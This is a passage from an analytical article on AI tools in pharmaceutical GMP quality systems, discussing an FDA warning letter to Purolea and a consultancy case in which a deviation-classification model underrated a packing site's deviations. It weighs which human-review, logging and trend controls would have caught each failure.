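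Richardson says no one at Purolea knew enough about GMP to tell when the AI was wrong. This fits the letter better than the explanation in Hubmayr's *What You're Not Told by AI*, an article on ISPE's blog. Hubmayr presents the case as automation bias, in which polished text leads reviewers to check less. The letter gives little support for this, because automation bias affects people who could have noticed the error. Purolea apparently had nobody who knew that process validation was compulsory, so a course on AI's weaknesses would not have helped. Hubmayr also puts the company's reply about the AI in quotation marks, though FDA only paraphrased it.

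The case is a poor guide to how inspectors would treat a competent plant. Purolea failed at basic hygiene and testing, and might well have received a warning letter even if it had never used AI. The letter does not show how much review would have satisfied FDA, or how the agency would judge a quality unit that reads every AI draft and still misses an error.

NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* counts this letter as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. Asa Waldstein, a compliance consultant quoted there, considers it the first to go into detail about using AI in quality systems. One of the earlier letters, from February 2025, was about AI-based devices that a company had marketed without proper authorisation, according to Hubmayr.

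Hubmayr concludes that a drug company remains responsible if its contract packer classifies deviations with an AI tool, because FDA regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer. The company should ask which tools the packer uses, how it records human review and what happens when the model changes, and put the answers in the quality agreement.

### The deviation tool that missed one site

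Bhandari's case, published in Pharmaceutical Online on 4 November 2026, is almost the reverse of Purolea's. The client had a working quality team, which approved every classification the tool proposed, even though the tool was trained on sterile manufacturing data and never rated the packing site's deviations above "medium".

A torn carton or misplaced leaflet is often a minor matter, and a reviewer who approved a "low" rating on Monday had no reason to connect it with a colleague's "medium" on Thursday. Only a periodic review that compared the sites revealed the fault.

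A dashboard of override rates would not have helped and might have been reassuring, because if reviewers accepted nearly everything from the packing site, the tool would have appeared to work especially well there.

Bhandari's account leaves out most of what is needed to judge how serious the failure was. It does not give the number of deviations, the number that should have been rated high, or the dates. It is also unclear whether the client reopened the files, whether any affected batch reached patients, and whether the same team had treated packing faults as minor before it had the tool.

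Outsiders can't check these points because the client is anonymous. Bhandari works for a consultancy, TrustBridge Compliance, and the case supports the kind of oversight that compliance consultancies advise on. That is no reason to disbelieve the account, since models are known to perform badly on data unlike their training data, and Bhandari reports a failure by his or her own client. The case is good evidence that careful people can approve a long series of wrong classes, but it doesn't show how often they do.

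### The control that would have caught each fault

| Control | Purolea's documents | The packing site's classes |
|---|---|---|
| Label | No. The company knew that AI had written them | A plain AI label, probably not. A warning that the model had no packing data might have helped |
| Review of each item | **Yes**, by someone who knew GMP | It failed in practice |
| Log | No. It would have preserved the text without showing what was missing | Not alone. It would have supplied the data for a trend |
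| Trend analysis | No. There was no series of results to compare | **Yes**, once somebody compared the sites |

At Purolea, one competent review would have been enough to catch the missing process validation. Because this was an omission, the reviewer would have had to check the AI's text against a list of GMP requirements, not just read it for mistakes. ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, calls for people who review AI decisions to have appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence. Sign-off by someone without that knowledge would not have corrected the omission.

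Item-by-item review at the packing site missed some deviations that should have been classed as high-risk, though it had a fair chance of catching them. Bhandari's team could identify them afterwards, so at least part of the evidence was probably in the files. Reviewers might have caught some of them if they had classed each case before seeing the AI's suggestion. Trend analysis did find the problem, but late, because it needs enough cases to form a pattern. The probability test for a site with no high-risk cases, if run monthly, could have flagged a possible problem sooner than an occasional periodic review.

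An earlier control would have taken less work than any of these. Before using the tool at that site, the client could have tested it on twenty closed packing deviations with known classes, including a few high-risk ones. The people deciding whether to switch it on would then have seen it rate the serious ones "low" or "medium".
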